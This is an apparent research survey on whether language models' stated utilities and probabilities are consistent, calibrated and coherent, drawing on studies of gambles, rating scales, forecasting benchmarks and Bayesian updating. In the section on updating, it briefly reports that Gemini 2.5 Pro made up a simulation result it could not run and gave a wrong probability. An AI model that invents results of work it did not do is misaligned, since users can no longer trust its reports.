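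### Why asking again does not help

Ford and colleagues split each answer into what the best-fitting values imply, a persistent discrepancy specific to the question, and random noise that differs from call to call. Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers, a common way to deal with unsteady answers, shrinks only the noise.

In the flight example, suppose the direct answers average $15 with a standard deviation of $30. The standard error of the average is then about $8 for 15 answers and less than $1 for 1,500. But asking more often only brings the average closer to $15, and the maximum prices still imply $50.

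If the noise has the same variance σ² for every question, the expected squared error of the fit is

((*Q* − *k*) / *Q*) × (σ² / *n*) + the average squared discrepancy,

where *Q* is the number of questions, *k* is the number of values that the fit can adjust independently, and *n* is the number of calls per question. Raising *n* reduces the first term and leaves the second alone. A user who sees the same average every time might take it for a reliable estimate, when another question would have produced a different and equally steady average.

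Small discrepancies can also build up. In a supplementary test, Ford and colleagues took four simple changes, such as a longer flight or a larger apartment, and divided each into smaller steps. With two steps, the sum of the answers differed from the direct answer by between 0.5% and 8.3% of the price, depending on the model. With 16 steps, the difference was between 10.5% and 36.2%. Errors in the same direction accumulate over a long sum, whereas random errors would partly cancel. If each step is worth $1.25 and a model estimates it at $2, then 16 steps come to $32 instead of $20. Four changes are too few to show how fast the error usually grows, but given these results, a program that adds up many small comparisons looks risky.

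None of this shows which answer is closer to what the user wants. Ford and colleagues recommend checking a model's judgments against those of real people where possible, and running the same audit on the items a program will handle. They note that people also give inconsistent valuations, and that nobody has yet compared people and models on these questions.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

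In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a conflict between people's choices and the prices they set. For example, a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30 both have an expected payoff of $9. Many people choose the safer gamble but ask for more money when selling the riskier one, so their prices rank the two gambles in the opposite order from their choices.

Language models show the same pattern. In an experiment with 28 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 chose between the gambles in some conversations and named a selling price for each gamble in others, answering each question ten times. The choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time on average at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest.

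The first of these figures is less striking than it looks, because a model that chose and priced gambles at random would disagree with itself 50% of the time. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. At the lowest settings, the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the opposite in only 9.5%. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%. Disagreements were rare when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so the models were not simply failing to compare gambles.

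We can also calculate the minimum disagreement across all ways of pairing the answers. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, at least 45% of the choices must conflict with the prices. This minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. The disagreement that came from pairing variable answers fell from about 14 percentage points to under 4, so reasoning removed most of it but left most of the gap between choices and prices.

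Such a gap may not mean that the model lacks a stable preference. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that people can show one even when their preferences are stable. For example, someone who always slightly prefers the safer of two gambles might choose it 90% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time, because pricing is harder and so the answers are noisier. The shares would differ by 30 percentage points even though the preference stayed the same. But if the noise is equally likely to push an answer either way, a stable preference can't put the two shares on opposite sides of 50%, because both methods should favour the same gamble more often than not.

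O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out what this implies for groups of people with different preferences, then reexamined 323 earlier experiments. Most had found people more cautious in their choices than in their prices, which researchers had taken as a sign of unstable preferences. Even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the experiments clearly conflicted with stable preferences.

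Some newer experiments recorded both choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a sharper test of whether preferences are stable. With added assumptions about the shape of the noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 datasets. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the datasets and less cautious in the other half. Noise can explain much of the older evidence, but people's preferences do seem to shift with the question.

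The models' average minimum disagreement of 27.1% doesn't show whether noise alone explains it. It could come from many pairs like the 90% and 60% above, which noise can explain, or from pairs like the 80% and 35%, which it can't. The one-sided direction doesn't rule out noise either, because a model with a steady preference for safer gambles and noisy prices would also err in that direction. To find out, we would need to count the pairs on which the two shares fall clearly on opposite sides of one half. This test suits models better than people, because a model can answer the same question afresh as often as we like.

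The argument is weaker against the results for flights and hotels, because Ford and colleagues compared average dollar amounts. Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a price changes how often one gamble is priced above another, but it cancels out in the average.

### Changing the rating scale

Many stated utilities are ratings with no unit, and the choice of scale can change such ratings. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models use 16 scales to rate the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. The scales varied in length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), in whether they allowed decimals, and in whether they ran from a negative number to a positive one or started at zero or one. These are ratings of texts, not utilities, so the results bear on stated utilities only by analogy.

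To compare the scales, the researchers converted every rating to a position between 0 and 1:

position = (rating − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

On a common range from 0 to 1, a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75, as does a 1 on a scale from −2 to 2. Changing only one feature of the scale moved the ratings by about 0.10 on average. It also moved about 20% of the texts into a different third of the scale, for example from "moderately toxic" to "extremely toxic".

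Some shift in a model's judgments is unavoidable on short scales because of rounding. If the judgments were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to the three values of a three-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average. Jo and colleagues found a shift of 0.146 when they switched between decimals and whole numbers on such scales, so rounding could account for most of it. On a 21-point scale, rounding would move the judgments by only about 0.013, but they found a shift of 0.078. Rounding explains very little of that shift, though some of it may be variation between runs, because the models generate their answers partly at random.

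The effect was largest for toxicity, where changing the scale moved between 29% and 40% of the comments into another third. Negative numbers caused much of this movement. On decimal scales that ran from negative to positive, the models put about half of the comments in the top third, compared with between 12% and 22% when the scale had no negative numbers. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models took zero to mean "not toxic", although the instructions gave that meaning to the lowest number. A mildly toxic comment rated 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 would then be 70% of the way up the scale, which is in the top third.

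A utility scale can cause the same confusion. Zero could mean the worst outcome on the list, an outcome that is neither good nor bad, or no change from the present. A scale from −100 to 100 suggests a different meaning for zero than a scale from 0 to 100 does.

Jo and colleagues gave the models a detailed rubric that broke toxicity down into insults, threats and similar elements, but the ratings remained just as sensitive to the scale. For three models, they also raised the amount of reasoning from the lowest level to the highest, which reduced the average shift by only 0.006 to 0.016. The share of texts that changed category when the number of points on the scale changed did not fall, and for Qwen3.8 27B it rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

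A shift of a tenth would be ten points on a scale from 0 to 100, enough to reverse a close decision. The order of the ratings seems more stable than their size. For film reviews, the rank correlation between model and human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.95 on all 16 scales. For toxicity, however, it never exceeded 0.38, perhaps because the human figure was the share of people who found a comment toxic rather than how toxic they found it.

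Offering neutral answers also affects some models much more than others. In the *Mind the Gap* experiments, Google's Gemma-3-4B answered "equal preference" about 70% of the time and Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", while Meta's Llama models largely still chose one of the options.

### Order and framing in reasoning models

Some models hardly react to changes in presentation. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between two gambles, and the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose almost the same way whichever gamble came first. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often changed their choice with the order. Asking the conversational models for one sentence of justification brought most of them closer to choosing the higher expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical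 explanation often moved them away from it again.

The reasoning models chose much as a perfect maximizer of expected payoff would. Their choices had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with the maximizer's, compared with less than 0.5 for the leading conversational models. Pairs of open models help explain the difference. For example, Qwen2.5 7B is a conversational model, but the version with extra training in mathematics belongs with the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference between the groups. Six of the 20 models are intermediate stages in the training of one family, Olmo 3, so the sample is less varied than 20 separately developed models would be.

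The study also reports that reasoning models resist *framing effects*, which are changes in answer caused by rewording the same decision problem. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) includes a classic example from psychology. In the first version, someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

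Ge and colleagues offered a choice between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500, then turned both amounts into losses. The expected payoffs are $4,000 and $3,500, so a payoff maximizer takes the gamble when the amounts are gains and the certain option when they are losses. Their consistency index counts this reversal as consistent. But a cautious person with stable utilities might choose the certain option both times and be scored as inconsistent. The result shows that reasoning models follow expected payoffs for gains and losses alike, which is weaker evidence about framing in the strict sense. The order test doesn't have this problem, because swapping the order of two gambles doesn't change either one.

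Bini and colleagues found the opposite trend in models from 2023 and 2024. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once, the newer Claude 3 Haiku three times, and the larger Claude 3 Opus four times. These answers violate expected utility, and Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made the models imitate human taste. These models all predate the reasoning models in the later study, so the trend may well have reversed since.

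Unlike with flights and hotels, a model can also calculate which gamble is better. Reasoning gives the same expected payoff in either order, but no formula converts a harbour view or a shorter journey into dollars. GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering in the study of flights and hotels and still failed all nine tests. Ge and colleagues also asked only for choices, and a model can answer one type of question consistently yet contradict those answers when asked another type. In the experiment on selling prices, the models faced equally explicit gambles at their highest reasoning settings, and their prices still often conflicted with their choices.

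Even for gambles, choices were less steady when Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The conversational models' choices changed dramatically, and those of most of the smaller open reasoning models changed a good deal. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed theirs only a little. Some change is reasonable, because a short list can misrepresent the odds. One pair of gambles had expected payoffs of 33 and 32.64, so the worse gamble could easily look better in a list of 20 payoffs. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it can't show how far the results extend.

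The order in which options are presented matters most when the options are close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports results for Qwen 3 14B, which chose between investment portfolios presented in both orders. Position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 16% of the choices that required trading return against risk, and 39% of those between portfolios of about equal utility.

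### Rewording and repeated runs

Rewording a question without changing its content seems to affect the answers less than the changes described so far. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was asked which of two countries it preferred on various traits. It gave 63,000 answers across five contexts, including a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay, and another 63,000 after the instructions were paraphrased. The paraphrases shifted its preferences far less than the change of context did. If the preferences were the model's own, they should be the same in an essay as in a Reddit post, so the answers may partly reflect what the model predicts such a text would contain.

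How stable a number is when the prompt is paraphrased also depends on the model. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms for a user 240 times, and worked out from the choices how much each feature was worth. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a harbour view was worth HK$264, meaning that it made a room more likely to be chosen by as much as a HK$264 price cut did. Gemini's figures stayed fairly stable when the researchers paraphrased the prompt, while those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B varied more. The researchers had already dropped four smaller models, which tended to pick the first room regardless of its features and sometimes appeared to prefer higher prices, so these results describe the better cases.

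A longer description may also raise a feature's value. Access to the hotel club was worth HK$1,874 to Llama 3.3 70B when the prompt mentioned that it included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, and HK$864 when it didn't. Reusens and colleagues warn that sellers could exploit this by describing some features at length. But their test doesn't separate length from content, because a club that serves breakfast and cocktails is worth more than one the user knows nothing about. A fairer test would add words that carry no information.

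The simplest test is to repeat the question unchanged. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open models the same prompt three times and measured how well the answers agreed. The models judged whether summaries were accurate, rated their quality from 1 to 5, and picked the better of two chatbot conversations.

Raw agreement can mislead in such tests. If a model labels 95% of summaries as accurate, two runs that assigned labels at random at that rate would agree about 90.5% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. For the accuracy of summaries, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.33, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63 and Qwen3 32B scored 0.79. For the chatbot conversations, the scores were lower, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively.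 Even Qwen, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

These results come from open models from 2024 and 2025 judging texts, and current models may be steadier. The ranking of the three suggests that newer models repeat their answers more reliably. The results also give reason to be wary of single answers, because a program that asks only once gets one of several possible answers and can't tell how much they vary.

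Taking the majority verdict of three runs helped a little. On the accuracy of summaries, it raised agreement with human labels from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned off random sampling, so that each model always gave its most likely answer. Agreement with human labels was then 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average single run. They conclude that this setting hurts performance, but differences this small are within or close to the normal variation between runs.

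Switching off the randomness in a model's output makes its estimate repeatable but not more accurate. It also hides the variation that would have shown how uncertain the estimate was. In the hotel study, Reusens and colleagues minimized this randomness, but the estimated value of club access still fell by more than half when they shortened its description.

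## Whether stated probabilities match outcomes and the laws of probability

Probabilities are easier to check than utilities. Once the outcomes of enough events are known, we can test a model's calibration by comparing its forecasts with how often the events happened. Even before then, we can check whether its probabilities for related events fit together. For instance, the chance of rain and the chance of no rain must add up to 1. Probabilities that obey all such rules are *coherent*. A model can have either property without the other, and poor calibration and incoherence harm different decisions.

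### Scoring forecasts

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. For each yes-or-no question, we count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract that number from the stated probability, and square the difference. The *Brier score* is the average of these squares, and a lower score is better.

| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
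|---|---|---|---|
| Rain falls on Monday | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The train is on time | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| The bill passes | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The share price rises | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| The striker scores | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.134 |

Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Two of these five events happened, so answering with their overall frequency, or *base rate*, of 0.4 every time would have scored 0.24. The base-rate score is harder to beat. When most events in a set turn out the same way, a forecaster can score well without knowing anything about the individual questions.

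Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to write what they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a probability of 0.7 and writes *q* expects a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*². The expected penalty is smallest at *q* = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Exaggerating to *q* = 1 raises it to 0.30.

To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities and compare each group's average probability with the share of its events that happened. If a group has 100 events forecast at 0.7 and 55 happen, its gap is 0.15. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by group size.

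The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is higher when the groups' frequencies are further from the base rate, *f*. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals *f* × (1 − *f*). A forecaster who always gives the base rate has zero reliability and zero resolution, so their score equals the uncertainty.

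### Results on real forecasts

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The models saw only the question and could not search the web. On about 1,500 questions decided from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always guessing the base rate would have scored about 0.216. Some of these events happened before the newest models' training data ended, which could have improved those models' scores, yet Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

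For Claude Opus, reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, which gives a score of 0.193. The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so forecasts typically missed the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points, though some of that is chance variation within the groups. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.181. The model's limited ability to tell which events were more likely was a larger problem, which is unsurprising because it had no access to the news.

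*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four leading models, which searched the web before each of the 104 matches and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The expected calibration error for the result each model gave the highest probability ranged from 0.068 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.116 for Claude Opus 4.8. All four models were underconfident, as their favourites won more often than forecast.

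With so few matches, these errors are hard to interpret. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 104 picks fell evenly into five or six groups, luck alone would produce an expected calibration error of about 0.08 or 0.09. Luck would usually put some groups above forecast and others below, whereas here the favourites did better than forecast for every model. But the models chose the same favourite in 92% of matches, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Bookmakers' favourites also did unusually well. Teams with about a 48% chance of winning according to the odds won 62% of the time, and a tournament with few upsets makes any sensible forecaster look underconfident.

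*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the same matches, found no consistent bias. It averaged the forecasts of seven models and checked the probabilities of all three results, not just the favourite. The averaged probabilities broadly matched how often each result occurred, with deviations in several probability ranges. Averaging could hide opposite errors in individual models, but it probably hid little here because the models' forecasts were so similar.

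The model with the most accurate probabilities did not make the most profitable bets. Ding and colleagues also gave each model up to $100 of virtual money to bet on each match. Claude had the best Brier score of the four models by a tiny margin, but lost 18.1% of the money it staked, while Grok gained 10.3%. Claude bet against the bookmakers' favourite 58% of the time. The bookmakers' odds had a slightly better Brier score than any of the models, so when Claude's probability made a bet look profitable, the error was often in that probability. An error of a few percentage points barely affects a Brier score, but a bettor who looks for disagreements with the market selects the questions on which those errors are largest.

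ForecastBench, a continuing test with questions taken from prediction markets or generated from databases, provides the broadest comparison with people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from Cassi AI, retrieves current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

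Models had improved quickly. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, gave difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for one run a year later. Superforecasters then led by 0.017. These scores aren't comparable to the Polymarket scores because the questions were different.

However, the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with stay fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says that its extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

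A contest with new human forecasts gave a similar result. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten AI systems with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. Its score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability the AI team gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the professionals gave. The AI team averaged −1.25, roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability 1% lower than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the average was −20.03, equivalent to a probability 18% lower. The 2026 difference could be due to chance, although nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

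Both contests measure overall accuracy, and neither published a calibration curve with these results. A system that scores this well can't be wildly miscalibrated, but it could still have a moderate bias in one range of probabilities. The results also come from an elaborate system that uses search and several models, so they don't measure how well a chatbot does when a user asks it for a percentage.

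Calibration also varies with the subject. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found leading models underconfident about whether evidence supported a claim, although they distinguished good evidence from bad better than chance. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found a model far too optimistic about its own chances of solving open conjectures. A correction that raises a model's probabilities in one field could therefore make them worse in another. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models on 200 multiple-choice questions and reports Brier scores from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Newer models were not always better calibrated.

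### Bets that lose whatever happens

Checking coherence doesn't require waiting for outcomes. If a ticket pays $1 when a bill passes, someone who gives the bill a 0.62 chance of passing should be willing to buy or sell the ticket for 62 cents.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.62 to "the bill will pass" and, in another conversation, 0.50 to "the bill will not pass". Someone who treated these probabilities as fair prices would pay $1.12 for two tickets, one on each statement, that each pay $1 if the statement is true. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer loses 12 cents whether or not the bill passes. If the probabilities added up to only 0.90, the same person would sell both tickets for 90 cents and have to pay out $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

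The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that this connection is general. If someone's probabilities break the laws of probability, there is a set of bets, each fair by those probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. No finite set of fair bets can do this if the probabilities obey the laws, because each bet then has an average payoff of zero, and so does any combination of them. A combination that lost money in every possible case would have a negative average.

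Inconsistent probabilities matter even in a travel assistant that nobody bets against, since the losing bet only shows that the numbers can't all be right. Suppose a program acts when the probability that a bill will pass exceeds 0.55. With the numbers above, the program acts if we ask the model whether the bill will pass, but not if we ask whether it will fail and subtract the answer from 1.

Incoherent forecasts also have worse Brier scores than they need to. If a model gives a bill a 0.62 probability of passing and a 0.50 probability of failing, lowering both numbers by 0.06 makes them add up to 1. This reduces the total squared error by 0.0072 whether the bill passes (from 0.3944 to 0.3872) or fails (from 0.6344 to 0.6272). We still don't know the true probability, though, because either of the original numbers might have been right.

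### Tests of the probability laws

Zhu and Griffiths reported in January 2024, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, that models' probabilities systematically broke rules of this kind in ways that resembled human errors. For example, the probabilities of any two events A and B must add up to the same total as the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B". Those models are now old, and the tests involved only two events at a time.

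*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three later models on questions adapted from ForecastBench. It used ten sets of questions for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, a narrower event should not be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and two wordings of the same event should have the same probability.

For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. A trader could sell the model a ticket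 that pays $1 if the second event happens for 80 cents, and buy a similar ticket on the first event for 60 cents. If Russia controlled 75% or more, the two payments would cancel, and otherwise the trader would owe nothing, so the trader would keep at least 20 cents in every case.

The failure rates may overstate the problem, because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small. A model that answered 0.30 or 0.35 at random, whatever the wording, would fail the rewording test half the time. Not all the rewordings were exact either. In one pair, Filbry and colleagues treated blocking a rule and striking it down as the same event, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But Gemini gave the higher probability to striking the rule down, which is the narrower event, so it should not be more likely.

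Asking the questions in one conversation removed most of the violations. Gemini then failed in three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 31B in one. The older Qwen 2.5 32B also improved markedly. A model that can see its earlier answer can calculate the next one from it. If it has just written 0.35 for a blockade, it can subtract that from 1 to get 0.65 for no blockade. But if the researchers had asked about no blockade first, it might have written 0.88 for that and then 0.12 for a blockade. Both pairs sum to 1, but they could lead to different decisions. Asking the questions together therefore makes the numbers usable as a set, but doesn't show that they are stable.

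*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) measured the size of the deviations and compared them with random variation. The study tested TypeSafe's Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, on 160 cases. Each case had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In 100 cases, the models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The other 60 were medical research questions.

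For each label, the researchers asked Qwen in separate requests whether the label applied and whether it did not, which made 480 pairs of questions. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways. The *verbal* answer was a probability that Qwen wrote. The *first-token* readout was the probability, calculated from Qwen's internal scores, that the first word of its reply would be "yes" rather than "no".

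| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, verbal answer | 0.122 | 11.9% | 10 | 47 |
| Qwen, first-token readout | 0.293 | 66.5% | 196 | 4 |

The last two columns count the pairs in which both probabilities fell on the same side of 0.5. For such a pair, a program with a cutoff at 0.5 would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. The two readouts of Qwen err in opposite directions, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how researchers extract the probability. Qwen's 960 verbal answers took only eight different values, and 70.1% of them were 0.05 or 0.95. Its verbal answers for a statement and its negation were usually consistent, but when they weren't, the error was large.

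Jev's deviation was about five times what its variation between repeated requests would produce, so noise doesn't explain it. The deviation was largest for middling probabilities, averaging 0.142 when Jev gave a statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when the probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. It is therefore most likely to change decisions that use a cutoff near one half.

Small deviations on single statements also added up. When Li, He and Li asked about each of the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1, and Qwen's first-token probabilities to 0.71. Putting all of a case's questions into one request did not change Jev's deviation for negations, in contrast to the chat models of Filbry and colleagues, which had access to their earlier answers. A multiple-choice question made Jev's probabilities add up to 1, but they differed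 from its yes-or-no probabilities for the same labels by 0.091 on average. Rescaling the yes-or-no probabilities to add up to 1 did not remove the difference.

These results probably understate what reasoning models can do, because the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning. They cite an experiment in which GPT-5's probabilities for events and their negations summed to almost exactly 1. Rules that involve more than two outcomes are harder to satisfy, as Jev's results show, and a model can pass the negation test but fail these rules.

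### Updating on evidence

Probabilities also have to follow Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives. We multiply the earlier probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins, so that models could not rely on remembered facts. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the range of measurements to expect from each protein. In one example, four proteins started with equal probabilities. The measurement was about 29 times as likely for one protein as for another and practically ruled out the remaining two, so the correct probabilities for the first two were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, but gave the exact answers when it reasoned first.

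In the simple versions of this task, reasoning brought the newer models close to the correct probabilities. Without reasoning, errors in updating also led models to choose worse experiments. After several experiments, every model assigned the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian program did.

Harder versions required a computer simulation. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this but could not run code and made up a simulation result, giving a protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct value was about 0.261. With access to code, it gave 0.266. A plausible written calculation is therefore poor evidence that the number is right, and a user should check that the program actually ran.

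In these tests the prompt supplied the probability of each measurement, but in real decisions a model usually has to estimate such figures itself. Its estimates can then contradict one another. Suppose a model gives a disease a 0.30 chance, and says that a positive test has a 0.8 chance if the patient has the disease and a 0.2 chance otherwise. After a positive test, the probability should be

(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

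If the model says 0.80, at least one of its four numbers must be wrong, although we can't tell which.

Chen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test and reached the conclusion in their title, *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's team multiplied models' own starting probabilities for four fixed hypotheses by the models' estimates of the evidence for each, then measured how far the models' updated probabilities were from the result. Yamin, Tang and colleagues apply a related test to medical cases, checking whether a model's overall probability equals the average of the probabilities it gives once a further finding is known.

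Filbry and colleagues ran their own version in a game of guessing an animal through yes-or-no questions. Reasoning again helped all three models that could use it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This is consistency with the model's own judgments, so a model that wrongly believed penguins can fly could update perfectly and still rule out a penguin when that was the right answer.

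### Which fault harms which decision

A forecaster who gives every student a 0.30 chance of dropping out and a 0.70 chance of staying is coherent, so no trader can exploit these probabilities with a sure-loss bet. With the costs from the earlier dropout example, support is worthwhile above a dropout probability of about 0.091, so a school that relied on this forecast would support everyone. If only five of 100 students drop out, this costs 95 × 100 = 9,500, whereas supporting no one would cost 5 × 1,000 = 5,000.

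Calibration errors like this harm any decision that compares a probability with a fixed cutoff or multiplies it by a cost. They do less harm when only the ranking matters. For example, a university that can support only ten students needs to find the ten at greatest risk, and forecasts that are all too high by the same amount will still identify them.

For an example of the opposite case, suppose there are 400 students. The model uses only attendance when asked whether a student will drop out, but only grades when asked whether the student will stay.

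| Attendance | Grades | Students who drop out | Stated chance of dropping out | Stated chance of staying | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0 of 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Good | Poor | 20 of 100 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Poor | Good | 20 of 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Poor | Poor | 40 of 100 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 students given a 0.1 chance of dropping out, 20 do, and of the 200 given a 0.3 chance, 60 do. The stated chances of staying also match the frequencies, and the two answers sum to 1 on average. A calibration check on either question would therefore miss that the two answers contradict each other for half the students. With a cutoff of 0.25, a student with good attendance and poor grades gets support if the program asks about staying but not if it asks about dropping out.

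Incoherence does the most harm when a program combines several answers, as an expected-utility calculation does. If the probabilities don't add up to 1, the program's choice can depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set, even though that zero is arbitrary. Suppose a gamble has three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 90, 60 and 10. Its expected utility is 53.3, so a sure option with a utility of 57 is better. If the program asks about each outcome separately and gets 0.38 every time, which is Jev's average for a statement about a single label, it calculates the gamble's expected utility as 0.38 × 160 = 60.8 and chooses the gamble. If 50 is subtracted from every utility, the gamble falls to 3.8 and the sure option to 7, so the program chooses the sure option.

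Li, He and Li advise against mixing probabilities from different types of question in one decision rule, or treating separate yes-or-no answers as a full set of probabilities. In the gamble, a single question that covers all the outcomes avoids the problem. It would not help the forecaster who gave every student a 0.30 chance of dropping out, because each student's chances of leaving and staying already add up to 1, and correcting them requires records of which students left.

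## How model utilities compare with people's own trade-offs

We can't check a model's utility estimates against events the way we can check its probability estimates. When a model estimates what a person or a population values, the best substitute is to check how closely its estimates match the trade-offs those people make.

Raw utility numbers from different sets of ratings can't be compared directly, because the unit and zero of a utility scale are arbitrary. If one set gives an extra year of life 6 points and an extra $1,000 of yearly income 3 points, while another gives them 20 and 10, both imply that a year of life is worth $2,000 of yearly income.

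People's own trade-offs are an imperfect standard because people can choose one option but put a higher price on another. Their behaviour outside surveys is also hard to interpret. For example, dangerous jobs pay more, but they also differ from safe jobs in other ways and attract people who mind danger less.

People's trade-offs are a test of a model's accuracy only when the model is estimating those trade-offs. An estimate of what Americans would give up for a longer life is wrong if they would really give up half as much. A model's own preference isn't an estimate, so a difference from people's preferences is not an error, though it may be a good reason not to let the model decide.

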